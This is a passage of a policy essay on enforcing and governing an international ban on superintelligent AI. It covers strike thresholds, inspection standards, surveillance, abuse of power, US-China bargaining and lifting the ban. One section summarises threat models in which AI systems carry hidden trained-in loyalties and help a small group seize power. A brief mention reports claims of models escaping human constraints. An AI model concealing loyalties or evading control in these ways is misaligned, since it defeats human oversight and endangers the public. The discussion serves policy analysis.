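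In this invented example, the strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and a nuclear war would kill 500 million people. Against an ordinary state, the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war is 1%, so *C* is about 5 million. Against a nuclear-armed state, the chance is 20%, so *C* is 100 million. The table shows how sure the government would need to be that the project exists.

| Deaths expected from a real project (*L*) | Ordinary state | Nuclear-armed state |
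|---|---|---|
| 80 million (1% chance of killing everyone) | 12.5% | Never worth it |
| 800 million (10% chance) | 1.25% | 25% |
| 8 billion (certain to kill everyone) | 0.125% | 2.5% |
| 100 trillion (also counting future people) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |

A LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* wrote that nearly everyone would call Yudkowsky's proposals deranged if the risk were about 1%, and would support them if it were above 50%. The first three rows partly bear this out. The calculation breaks down in the last row. No intelligence agency could be sure to within one in ten million that a foreign warehouse was innocent, so the formula would recommend bombing almost any building that might contain chips.

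The risk of extinction has to be counted on both sides, because a strike might also destroy the agreement and restart the race, which could kill everyone too. Let *p* be the probability that the suspected project is real. If a real project has a 50% chance of causing extinction and the strike has a 50% chance of stopping it, the strike removes a risk of 0.25 × *p*. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the strike breaks up the agreement, and that a new race would add 20 percentage points to the risk of extinction. This adds one percentage point to the risk, so the strike is worthwhile only if *p* is above 4%. If an attack on a nuclear power had a 40% chance of breaking up the agreement, *p* would have to be above 32%.

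These thresholds don't depend on whether extinction means 8 billion deaths or 100 trillion, because the number cancels out of the formula. They are still low enough to allow a strike on a project that probably doesn't exist. The formula also leaves out the possibility that an attack makes the danger worse, as may have happened in Iraq, and it compares a strike only with doing nothing. An inspection would usually be a much better choice if there is time for one.

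### How much evidence to require

Courts set a standard of proof in advance and keep to it even when the alleged crime is terrible, partly because the people deciding a frightening case are likely to misjudge it. Governments could do the same for suspected breaches of the ban. Article XII requires only "credible evidence", which one honest but mistaken informant might provide.

A stricter rule could require more evidence for each step beyond an inspection. Sanctions could follow if the suspect refused to admit inspectors, since an innocent state could end the sanctions by letting the inspectors in. A strike would require at least two independent kinds of evidence, and analysts from a country other than the accuser would have to examine the original evidence, not just a summary. That might have exposed some of the errors in the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

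The drawback is that guilty states would sometimes escape. In the earlier example, requiring both signs missed more than six cheats in ten. Anyone sure that ASI would kill everyone will find that unacceptable, but the rule would only delay force against those states while inspectors looked for better evidence. A delay of weeks matters much less against a small hidden cluster than against a huge data centre whose owner has just expelled the inspectors. Members could agree on a shorter procedure for the data centre, since nobody would need to guess what was inside.

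Intelligence agencies would resist showing their evidence for fear of exposing their sources, though they have sometimes shown it when the stakes were high. In October 1962 the American ambassador showed the Security Council spy-plane photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which made Soviet denials much harder to believe. Photographs of a data centre would be less convincing, because they would show that the building existed but not what its chips were doing.

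## Preventing abuse of the powers the ban creates

The people who enforce a ban on ASI would hold powers that are useful for many other things. Each of the main ones has at least one obvious route to abuse:

- Watching researchers. Under Article IX of the MIRI draft, inspectors could interview former AI researchers and track their jobs. A government could add a computer scientist who organises protests to the list, then question the scientist's friends about restricted research.
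- Licensing chips. The draft allows equipment that would let the Executive Council switch off chips remotely if it could not verify what they were doing. Council members in a trade dispute with Brazil could declare its data centres unverifiable and shut down the AI that its banks and hospitals use.
- Changing the rules in an emergency. A company could bribe the director of the technical body to classify a competitor's training method as restricted research.
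- Authorising force. A government could bomb a neighbour's military computing centre and say that it was hiding an AI project.
- Holding the only advanced AI. The head of the joint laboratory could use its models to take over a country.

Governments have used similar powers for other purposes before. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) gives the example of American encryption controls, which also helped officials spy on civilians.

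### Who decides

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the treaty that accompanied the book, has a council of fifteen countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and ten other countries serve two-year terms. In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, the council starts with only the United States and China, though it could expand.

| Decision | United States and China | Fifteen seats |
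|---|---|---|
| Order a challenge inspection | Both must agree | A majority |
| Keep an emergency rule after 30 days | Both must agree | A majority of those voting |
| Appoint or dismiss the director | Both must agree | Two-thirds |
| Set overall policy and the budget | Both must agree | A conference of all members, with one vote each |
| See the details of declared training runs | Both countries see them | The agency keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation |

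In both versions, the director can immediately change the computing limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, but thirty days is long enough to ruin a small company. Article III also does not require the director to wait before issuing the same change again.

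The two-country council protects the United States and China from each other, since either can veto the technical body's decisions. Smaller countries have little protection, because they have no vote even when the council invites them to its debates, and the two powers can amend the treaty without their consent. American and Chinese citizens also have little protection from their own governments. If China used the ban as an excuse to arrest dissidents, the United States could complain, but the council could not act without China's agreement.

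Fifteen seats would protect smaller countries better. The five permanent members would need three more votes for a majority of the full council. However, only ten members have to be present, and if only ten attended, six votes would be enough to keep an emergency rule. The United States and China would be exposed, because eight other countries could order an inspection of one of their military bases. Rich countries might also buy votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59% while it had a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

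A biased director would be hard to remove under either arrangement. If the director favoured China, China could block the dismissal, and so could any six members of a full council of fifteen. Neither arrangement does much to protect a person from their own government, because governments hold all the seats.

### How far surveillance might have to grow

At first, inspectors would mostly watch data centres and relatively few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 research staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the main chip companies, and millions or tens of millions know the technical basics of AI. If building dangerous AI became easier, governments would have reason to watch more of these people.

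The ban's enforcers would also have a reason to watch smaller computers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to 0.2 H100s after four years (16 / 3^4), roughly the speed of one expensive gaming computer. Enforcing that limit could mean registering home computers and searching houses. People can also train a model together over the internet, so the police might want to read or block encrypted traffic.

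The Internet Governance Project argues that a pause would need "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [computing and communications] capabilities worldwide". That is an exaggeration for the first few years, when a ban could concentrate on large data centres and a handful of chip factories, but it becomes more accurate as algorithms improve.

How soon the limit reaches gaming computers depends on the research ban. If the ban cut research to a tenth of its former effort, and progress slowed in proportion, it would take forty years instead of four. A government that wants to leave ordinary people's computers alone therefore has to watch researchers more closely. This is a good argument for acting early, while there are few researchers to watch. It also means that dropping the research ban would not be enough to avoid surveillance, because the limit would reach ordinary people's computers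 sooner.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in 2019, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, civilisation will eventually reach a point where it is very likely to be destroyed unless governments become much better at policing their citizens and cooperating with one another.

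One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000 people. If the police had a 99.9% chance of stopping each of 8,000 people, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.03% (0.999^8000).

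Policing would therefore have to be almost perfect. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones, while AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost about 1% of the world's output. Bostrom says his vulnerable world hypothesis gives governments a reason to want such powers, which they would have to weigh against the danger of tyranny, but he does not say they should build the system. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the plan as a cure-all, but a commenter replies that Bostrom discusses its dangers himself.

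Frontier AI still takes expensive chips and skilled people to build, unlike the homemade bomb in Bostrom's example. If it ever became as easy to build as that bomb, the problem would be worse, because hardly anyone wants to blow up a city, but many people would happily run a superintelligent AI to get rich or cure a relative, without believing that it was dangerous.

Bostrom also points out that a surveillance system takes years to build, while a government might need it within days of a discovery. The government could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused, but a later government could then turn it on its opponents. Bostrom replies that a system designed carefully in a calm period might be less dangerous than one put together by frightened officials in a crisis. That is possible, but it depends on the original rules surviving the crisis.

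### The risk of lasting totalitarianism

Tyrannies have usually ended through defeat in war, revolt, or the death of a leader whose successors wanted change. A worldwide tyranny would have no foreign enemies, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in Econlib (2008), estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He argued that setting up a world government to prevent catastrophes could easily lead to this outcome.

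The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that people who dislike their government's policies can often move to another country, but nobody could leave a world government. A worldwide AI ban has to remove this escape only for AI researchers, because it would fail if they could move to avoid it. The ban would be much less than a world government, since countries would keep their own laws, armies and elections.

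*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the same forum, says that a lasting tyranny would require several unlikely steps. The first is to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. An enforcement body could make this step easier because it would already have lists of the world's chips and experts, though it would not have an army.

Caplan's 5% estimate gives a rough idea of how much a ban would have to raise the risk of a lasting tyranny to outweigh its benefit. Spread evenly over a thousand years, 5% is about 0.005% a year, or 0.26% over a fifty-year ban. In an earlier example, a ban lowered the risk of extinction by 1.7 percentage points. If a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the ban would have to raise the risk of tyranny almost eightfold, to about 2%, to cancel that benefit. In the essay behind his estimate, Caplan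 raised the 5% fivefold, to 25%, if the number of countries fell to one.

On these numbers, the ban is still worthwhile, though not by a wide margin. The 5% is a guess made before AI could read everyone's messages, so the true figure may be higher. The danger could also outlast the ban if governments kept the surveillance system.

### Capturing the laboratory

A joint laboratory adds a different danger, because whoever controlled it could have the most capable AI in the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, explains why that could be enough to overthrow a government. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and a coup fails if too many of them refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

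- The AI might openly obey one leader, such as a president who insists that military robots follow presidential orders.
- It might have a secret loyalty, which its makers trained into it and which it hides until they need it.
- A few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

In the paper's example, the United States puts all its frontier AI work into one project in 2030. The project's head replaces the human researchers with AI that obeys only him. He orders this AI to make every later system, including the army's drones and tanks, secretly loyal to him. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the project's head has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

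This depends on AI that beats the best human experts in several fields, and on an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with machines. A laboratory that studied only existing models would be much less dangerous, but once it started to build more capable ones, its director could follow the same path. Companies can now test one another's models, but under a monopoly, outside auditors would have only weaker AI to help them check the laboratory's models for secret loyalties.

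A member state could also plant a secret loyalty in the laboratory's AI. The laboratory is supposed to share its safe products with all members, so a government that corrupted a few engineers might get AI loyal to it installed in every other member's ministries.

The host country could take control more easily, by sending troops to the site. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes safeguards against this for a project with nine founding members, led by the United States, which would host half the data centres. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. Each country would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

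These are good precautions, but the host could try to disconnect the switches before seizing the laboratory. Encryption protects a stored model better than a running one, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. The other members would need chips that keep the weights secret even from people who control the building, and nobody has shown that such chips could resist a great power for long.

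The United States would have 52% of the votes in this plan, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. China would not be a founder but could join later. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that a coalition of democracies would be better, partly because of a 24-country survey in which 64% of all respondents approved of being governed by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project. But a laboratory without China would do little to reassure China that its rivals were not planning to dominate it.

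### One project or several

*AGI and World Government* also considers what would happen if the first project to build human-level AI succeeded and its AI then improved very quickly. The project's board would decide what the AI should obey. If nobody stopped the board in time, it might be able to disarm other countries and become the world's government without anyone having voted for that.

A company is less likely to get that far than a government, because its government can monitor it and take it over. An alliance of governments is the hardest to stop, since it has more military power and fewer rivals. The note nevertheless favours an alliance, because its members could resist one another if one of them became authoritarian, though this protection depends on their willingness to do so.

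Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single project with several competing ones and concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging them would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The comparison assumes that development continues either way. Under a worldwide ban, competing laboratories would also bring back some of the race. A single laboratory could instead keep separate teams, as suggested earlier, each with a head appointed by a different country, and have them check one another's models for secret loyalties.

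### Would a race concentrate power more?

Scher and colleagues think that a race carries a far greater danger of authoritarian rule than a ban. They expect that a private company would build ASI, possibly with help from government agencies, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. A ban would prevent this and give countries time to decide how to govern ASI.

This is a strong reply if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. A government that tracks chips and interviews researchers has worrying powers, but far less power than someone with an obedient superintelligence. However, the reply depends on the company knowing how to align its superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely. If they are right, the main reason to prefer the ban is that it prevents extinction, and it matters less which tyranny would be worse.

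The case for a ban and a single laboratory is weaker when the alternative is milder regulation. Governments could license several companies, put auditors inside them and make them share their best models with more than one customer. Nobody would have sole control of the best AI, and governments would not need to count every chip in the world or forbid research. Forethought's 2026 comparison lists the concentration and abuse of power as a drawback of an international project compared with regulated private companies.

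Regulation might not keep the companies equally capable, though. If one automated its research first, it could far surpass the others within months, and its executives might hide how far ahead they were. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that the danger is serious even with several companies of similar ability. The government could take over the leading company, but government officials would then control the AI.

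If licensing cannot stop one company from pulling far ahead, MIRI's reply justifies a ban without a laboratory. But it cannot justify a laboratory that goes on to build ASI, because that would also put the ASI under the control of a few people.

### Which safeguards would help

Scher and colleagues suggest three protections: narrow powers, control by several countries, and openness. They also cite existing American surveillance as a precedent for the monitoring. The history of that surveillance shows how such protections can fail. In 2001 Congress let investigators demand records relevant to terrorism cases. Officials later used this power to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and a secret court that heard only the government's side approved it.

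The law had an expiry date, but Congress kept renewing it, and most of its members did not know how officials were using it. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court ruled that the collection was illegal, and Congress ended it. The power itself lapsed in 2020.

**Narrow mandates.** The MIRI draft's list of restricted research is meant to be narrow, but the draft's technical body can change the categories and so widen its own power. The treaty could let the director lower a numerical limit in an emergency but require a vote of all the members to extend the restrictions to new kinds of equipment or people. It should also forbid governments to use the lists of researchers and chips for any other purpose, and courts should reject evidence obtained through such misuse.

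**Expiry dates** work best on particular powers. If the whole ban had an expiry date, every company would know when to start preparing for the next race. But without one, a temporary measure can become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes short moratoriums, such as the one on some genetic engineering in 1974, from those that later become indefinite bans, and argues that an indefinite AI pause would probably do more harm than good. Governments could keep the limits on training in force but let the power to track researchers lapse every two or three years, unless their parliaments renewed it after seeing how officials had used it. The director's emergency changes should also lapse for good after thirty days unless the council approves them.

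Article XI allows only governments to bring complaints to the council. If the technical body wrongly forbade a researcher's work, the researcher would have to persuade a government to complain, and that government might be the one that wanted the work stopped.

Courts could help prevent abuse. In 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and European countries froze his assets without telling him the evidence. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that this violated his rights. The Security Council then appointed an official to review such cases, and removed Kadi from the list in 2012. To avoid such long delays, an AI treaty should include a tribunal that individuals can use from the start. The tribunal would help most in countries whose governments obey their own courts.

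The enforcement body could publish how many people it had interviewed, how many chips it had switched off and every emergency change, without naming people or revealing where inspectors would look next. The rules should also be public, because under a ban with criminal penalties people would need to know what was illegal. An American order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which AI models count as "covered frontier models", but that scheme is voluntary.

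**Divided control.** Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could put switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut off the other's chips. This would protect the two countries from each other, but smaller countries would have no switch. People outside government, such as judges and independent auditors, must also share control, because two governments can agree to ignore each other's abuses.

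For the laboratory, divided control matters more than the other safeguards, because a director with a loyal superintelligence could ignore a court. The members would have to test the switches and the split weights while the models were still too weak to help anyone bypass them. No one person, including the director, should be able to use the best model without leaving a record that staff from other countries can read. If the members could not make these controls work with existing models, they would have good reason not to let the laboratory build stronger ones.

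## Getting governments to join, and lifting the ban

The United States and China have most of the world's AI chips and nearly all the leading developers, so a ban would achieve little if either rejected it. To join, both would have to give up something they value.

### What each country would gain and lose

The United States would lose the chance to build ASI first, but China could not build it either. That may be a good trade if the American lead is only about six months. American companies could also keep selling their existing models.

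China would lose the chance to overtake the United States, and perhaps some of its plans for better AI chips. It would also start with far fewer chips than the United States, and Chinese officials could reasonably compare this with the Baruch Plan. But the MIRI draft would give China a veto on the council, and so an equal say in running the agreement.

Washington could also offer China chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Selling to Chinese data centres would be less dangerous if inspectors were watching what they did. China might keep the chips if it later left the agreement, so Washington would probably want to sell them slowly. China would have less to fear from an embargo once it could make enough advanced chips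 of its own, which is a reason to reach a deal early.

A government might want a halt even if it doubted that ASI would kill anyone. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also delay mass unemployment, new weapons that make a first strike tempting, and the misuse of AI by terrorists.

### When both countries would rather stop

Game theorists distinguish two situations that look alike to an outside observer. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. In a coordination problem, each side prefers to stop if the other does, and continues only because it expects the other to continue.

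Which one the United States and China face depends on how dangerous they think ASI is. Suppose a government gives these scores to the possible outcomes:

- 100 if it alone builds an ASI that obeys it.
- 70 if both countries keep the ban.
- 30 if its rival builds an obedient ASI.
- 0 if ASI kills everyone.

If both countries race, each is equally likely to win, so the outcome is worth 65 on average. The government then multiplies the value of every outcome in which somebody builds ASI by the chance that humanity survives it.

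| What happens | 10% chance that ASI kills everyone | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| It continues and its rival stops | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Both continue | 59 | 39 | 13 |
| It stops and its rival continues | 27 | 18 | 6 |

At 10%, the government faces a prisoner's dilemma. It should continue whatever its rival does, because continuing scores 90 against 70 if the rival stops, and 59 against 27 if the rival continues. At 40%, it would rather stop if its rival stops, so the two countries have a coordination problem. The change comes at 30%, where the value of building ASI alone falls to 70, the same as the value of a ban. For a government that scored a ban at 90, almost as good as victory, the change would come at 10%.

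Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% risk is enough to justify a ban. That is true for the two countries together, because a ban gives them a combined 140 points and no other outcome gives more than 117. But given the scores in the table, a government that cares only about its own score would still cheat.

Inspections can fix this. If inspectors catch a cheat early enough for the rival to restart its own work, the cheat's payoff is 59 instead of 90. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above about 64%, even with no other punishment.

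In a coordination problem, inspections matter because they give each side confidence that the other will stop. If a government thinks the race has a 40% chance of killing everyone, it should stop only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too. At 80%, it needs to be only 12% sure, because it has little to gain from winning a race that dangerous. But both governments have to believe in the danger. If Beijing thinks the risk is 40% and Washington thinks it is 10%, Washington will continue, and so will Beijing.

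Some company leaders describe a coordination problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. President Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China will gain an advantage. He may intend to continue whatever China does, or he may only doubt that China would stop. If China offered to stop and let American inspectors check, his response would help show which is true.

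### Taiwan

Inspectors would need access to TSMC's chip factories, most of which are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Taiwan's government would also be very reluctant to let Chinese officials into its most important factories.

Governments can get around the diplomatic problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear sites although Taiwan is not a member. Inspectors from countries that both sides accept could count the chips and send the figures to Washington and Beijing.

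The effect on Taiwan's security is harder to judge. Many Taiwanese think the world's dependence on their chips discourages China from attacking. A limit on chip production would reduce that protection, and the Taiwanese might fear that Washington would trade away their interests for a deal on AI. But a ban would also give China less reason to seize the factories, or to blockade them to stop the United States from using them to win a race. If China did invade, it could gain control of most new AI chips, so the agreement should require production to stop in that case.

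### Middle powers and states that refuse

A country with no chance of building ASI first has little to lose from a ban. By the scores above, it gets 70 if the great powers stop and at most 30 if they race. This may help explain why Finland and Norway have been more active at the UN than the countries with the leading companies. Some smaller countries also have leverage, such as the Netherlands through ASML's machines and South Korea through its memory chips.

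Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, wants Britain to lead the campaign for a moratorium, citing the country's work on the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines. The landmine treaty shows the limit of this approach, because the United States, China and Russia never joined it. A group of middle powers could still draft a treaty, train inspectors and keep unsafe AI products out of their markets.

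Scher and colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow once the United States and China agree. They would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on countries that still refused to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost every country joined, but India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

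Hunt notes that 98% of nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. That is a great success for a chemical weapons treaty, but one rich country in the other 2% could cause a ban on ASI to fail. The members should therefore find out who will refuse to join before they sell anyone large numbers of chips. An embargo might be enough against a country with few chips.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

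No government has agreed to halt the development of ASI, but the campaign for a ban has attracted people with little else in common. The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement included Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports.

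AI was a main subject when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better reporting of incidents. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

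Later that week, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The Americans call them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is misleading because Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. China calls them the China–US AI Dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two governments will discuss risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying he also expects them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

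When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement mentioned this. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can now bear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he adds that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

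At home, Trump has preferred voluntary measures. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he and about twenty technology executives agreed in late September on the White House Accord, which includes independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on good practice but sets no binding federal rules. Reuters reported in December that six companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These auditors would be useful under a ban, but the Accord does not limit what companies may train. The American and British bills that would ban ASI have little chance of becoming law soon.

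China has said more about the danger of AI than it has offered to do about it. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay shows that Party officials can now discuss extinction openly, but it does not commit China to stopping anything. Chinese leaders could believe its warnings and still want to build such AI first.

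### Support for a ban and for enforcing it

American polls give very different results depending on the choice they offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about the pace of development, while AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had voters choose between pairs of policies. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey about that bill, and TheBlaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll.

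| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Stop until someone can evaluate safety, slow down, keep the present pace, or speed up | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
| Politico, in TheBlaze, September | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% to 31% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September | Support or oppose a temporary pause and a ban on superintelligence | 68% to 25% |
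| AI Policy Institute, June | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |

Most people will accept a ban if the alternative is doing nothing, but they prefer safety rules when those are an option. That preference may depend on believing the rules would work. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% also wanted companies to show that they could control AI smarter than humans before building any, a rule that amounts to a ban if nobody can show that.

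These questions are about whether to stop, so the answers don't show whether voters would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, prison for researchers or air strikes on another country. The closest evidence is mixed. Among Republicans, 72% supported export controls on AI, as did 61% of Democrats. In a YouGov survey reported by the China Review News Agency, 85% of registered voters preferred working with China to reduce the risks over winning the race as fast as possible. But 69% in the Quinnipiac poll thought it important to keep competing with China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans are split on slowing down if it means falling behind.

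Americans may be more open to a joint laboratory than politicians assume. In early 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*) asked 2,000 adults whom they would trust most to run very capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", but more than half of those who chose some form of control picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. People who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to choose the multinational partnership. The question did not mention secrecy or a monopoly, either of which might have put some respondents off.

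### From a hotline to a halt

Since there is no support yet for the whole agreement, Scher and colleagues describe a possible route to it in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders declare principles for responsible AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections, and start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure communication lines. The two governments exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs.
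3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment while governments deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it has learned.

The planned incident channel belongs in stage two, though it is a much smaller step than giving advance notice of training runs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

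Starting small lets officials learn to work together before they have to trust each other with much, but nothing in the first three stages limits AI. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before signing it in 1993, and it took effect four years later. If the number of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would grow almost 18-fold during three years of talks, and inspectors who missed the same share of chips would miss almost 18 times as many. Governments could avoid some of this by freezing the largest training runs while they negotiate, as the nuclear powers did with bomb tests in 1958.

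### Would the rules work in China?

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can shut down a company's project. Critics object that China has no such regulators. Its agencies answer to the Communist Party, and may have to ignore a violation if senior officials want the project to succeed. *A Narrow Path* also treats the risk that a country abandons the rules mainly as a problem for its second phase, although a government could abandon them from the start.

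Local officials might also obstruct enforcement, because successful companies bring them prestige and investment. A city could help its favourite AI developer delay inspections or hide computing power. Some Chinese local governments did similar things with air pollution after 2013, under-reporting emissions and disabling monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Enforcement improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

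The critics suggest copying China's civilian nuclear industry instead. Its regulators are technically competent and work alongside international inspectors, though they are not independent either. An AI agreement could similarly require records that foreigners can check and central teams that bypass local officials. It could offer local authorities equipment and training, which would also let foreign staff see what was happening there.

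This is a good criticism of *A Narrow Path*, but it matters less for the MIRI draft, in which the United States and China would inspect each other's sites. A one-party state can also enforce a ban harshly once its leaders want one. The greatest danger is that those leaders order a secret project, which an independent regulator probably could not stop in the United States either.

### Who decides that the danger is over

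The October 2025 statement would keep the ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a long record of success in alignment research, agreement that the methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

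None of these is precise enough to settle an argument. "Broad consensus" could mean 60% of experts or 95%, and somebody has to choose the experts. After twenty years of restrictions, few of them would have recent experience of building advanced AI. Public support is also hard to measure in a country where people cannot criticise the government freely. The members could agree on numbers at the start, for example that at least 90% of a panel must put the risk of catastrophe below 1%, and that no panellist may work for a developer that would benefit.

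Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to lift the ban. This would make it hard for companies to get the ban lifted by lobbying one government. However, whichever of the two countries was behind in alignment research could keep the ban going until it caught up. The council would hold a review conference for all members every three years, but it would not have to follow their advice.

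Some supporters of the AI Futures Project's slowdown complain that the MIRI plan offers no way out of the ban. They accept that the world might need a halt lasting decades, but think that besides time, alignment research needs money, chips and capable models to study, all of which the ban would restrict. If they are right, the conditions for lifting the ban might never be met.

Defenders of the plan reply that its aim is clearly to build superintelligence one day, and that people with decades more knowledge will be better able to decide how to end the ban. They add that safety researchers who needed a large experiment could ask the international body for permission. The critics answer that once this body starts approving more capable AI, the result is something like the slowdown the critics themselves propose.

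By that point the two sides are much closer than they sound, though they still disagree about what evidence should be enough. The critics would allow more powerful models if guards, monitoring and restricted networks could stop a misaligned model from doing serious harm. The MIRI authors doubt that these precautions would make it safe to continue. The draft specifies who can end the ban but includes little about who would do the research needed to end it safely. A joint laboratory could do that research, while studying existing models would be safer but probably slower.

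### The jump after a ban

During a long ban, factories could keep making chips to run existing models, and researchers might secretly or accidentally find better training methods. If governments then removed every limit at once, developers could use all the extra chips and better methods in their first training run. The resulting model might be far more capable than any safety researchers had studied.

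Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world's stock of chips grows by 20% a year during a ten-year ban. It would be about six times as large at the end (1.2^10). If research continued at a tenth of its former effort, algorithms would become three times as efficient, and a training run could use about 19 times as much effective computation as before the ban. If research continued at 30% of its former effort, algorithms would become 27 times as efficient, and a training run could use about 170 times as much.

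| Research effort during the ban | Growth in effective computation after 10 years | Time to make the same gain before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19-fold | 1.4 years |
| 30% | 170-fold | 2.5 years |

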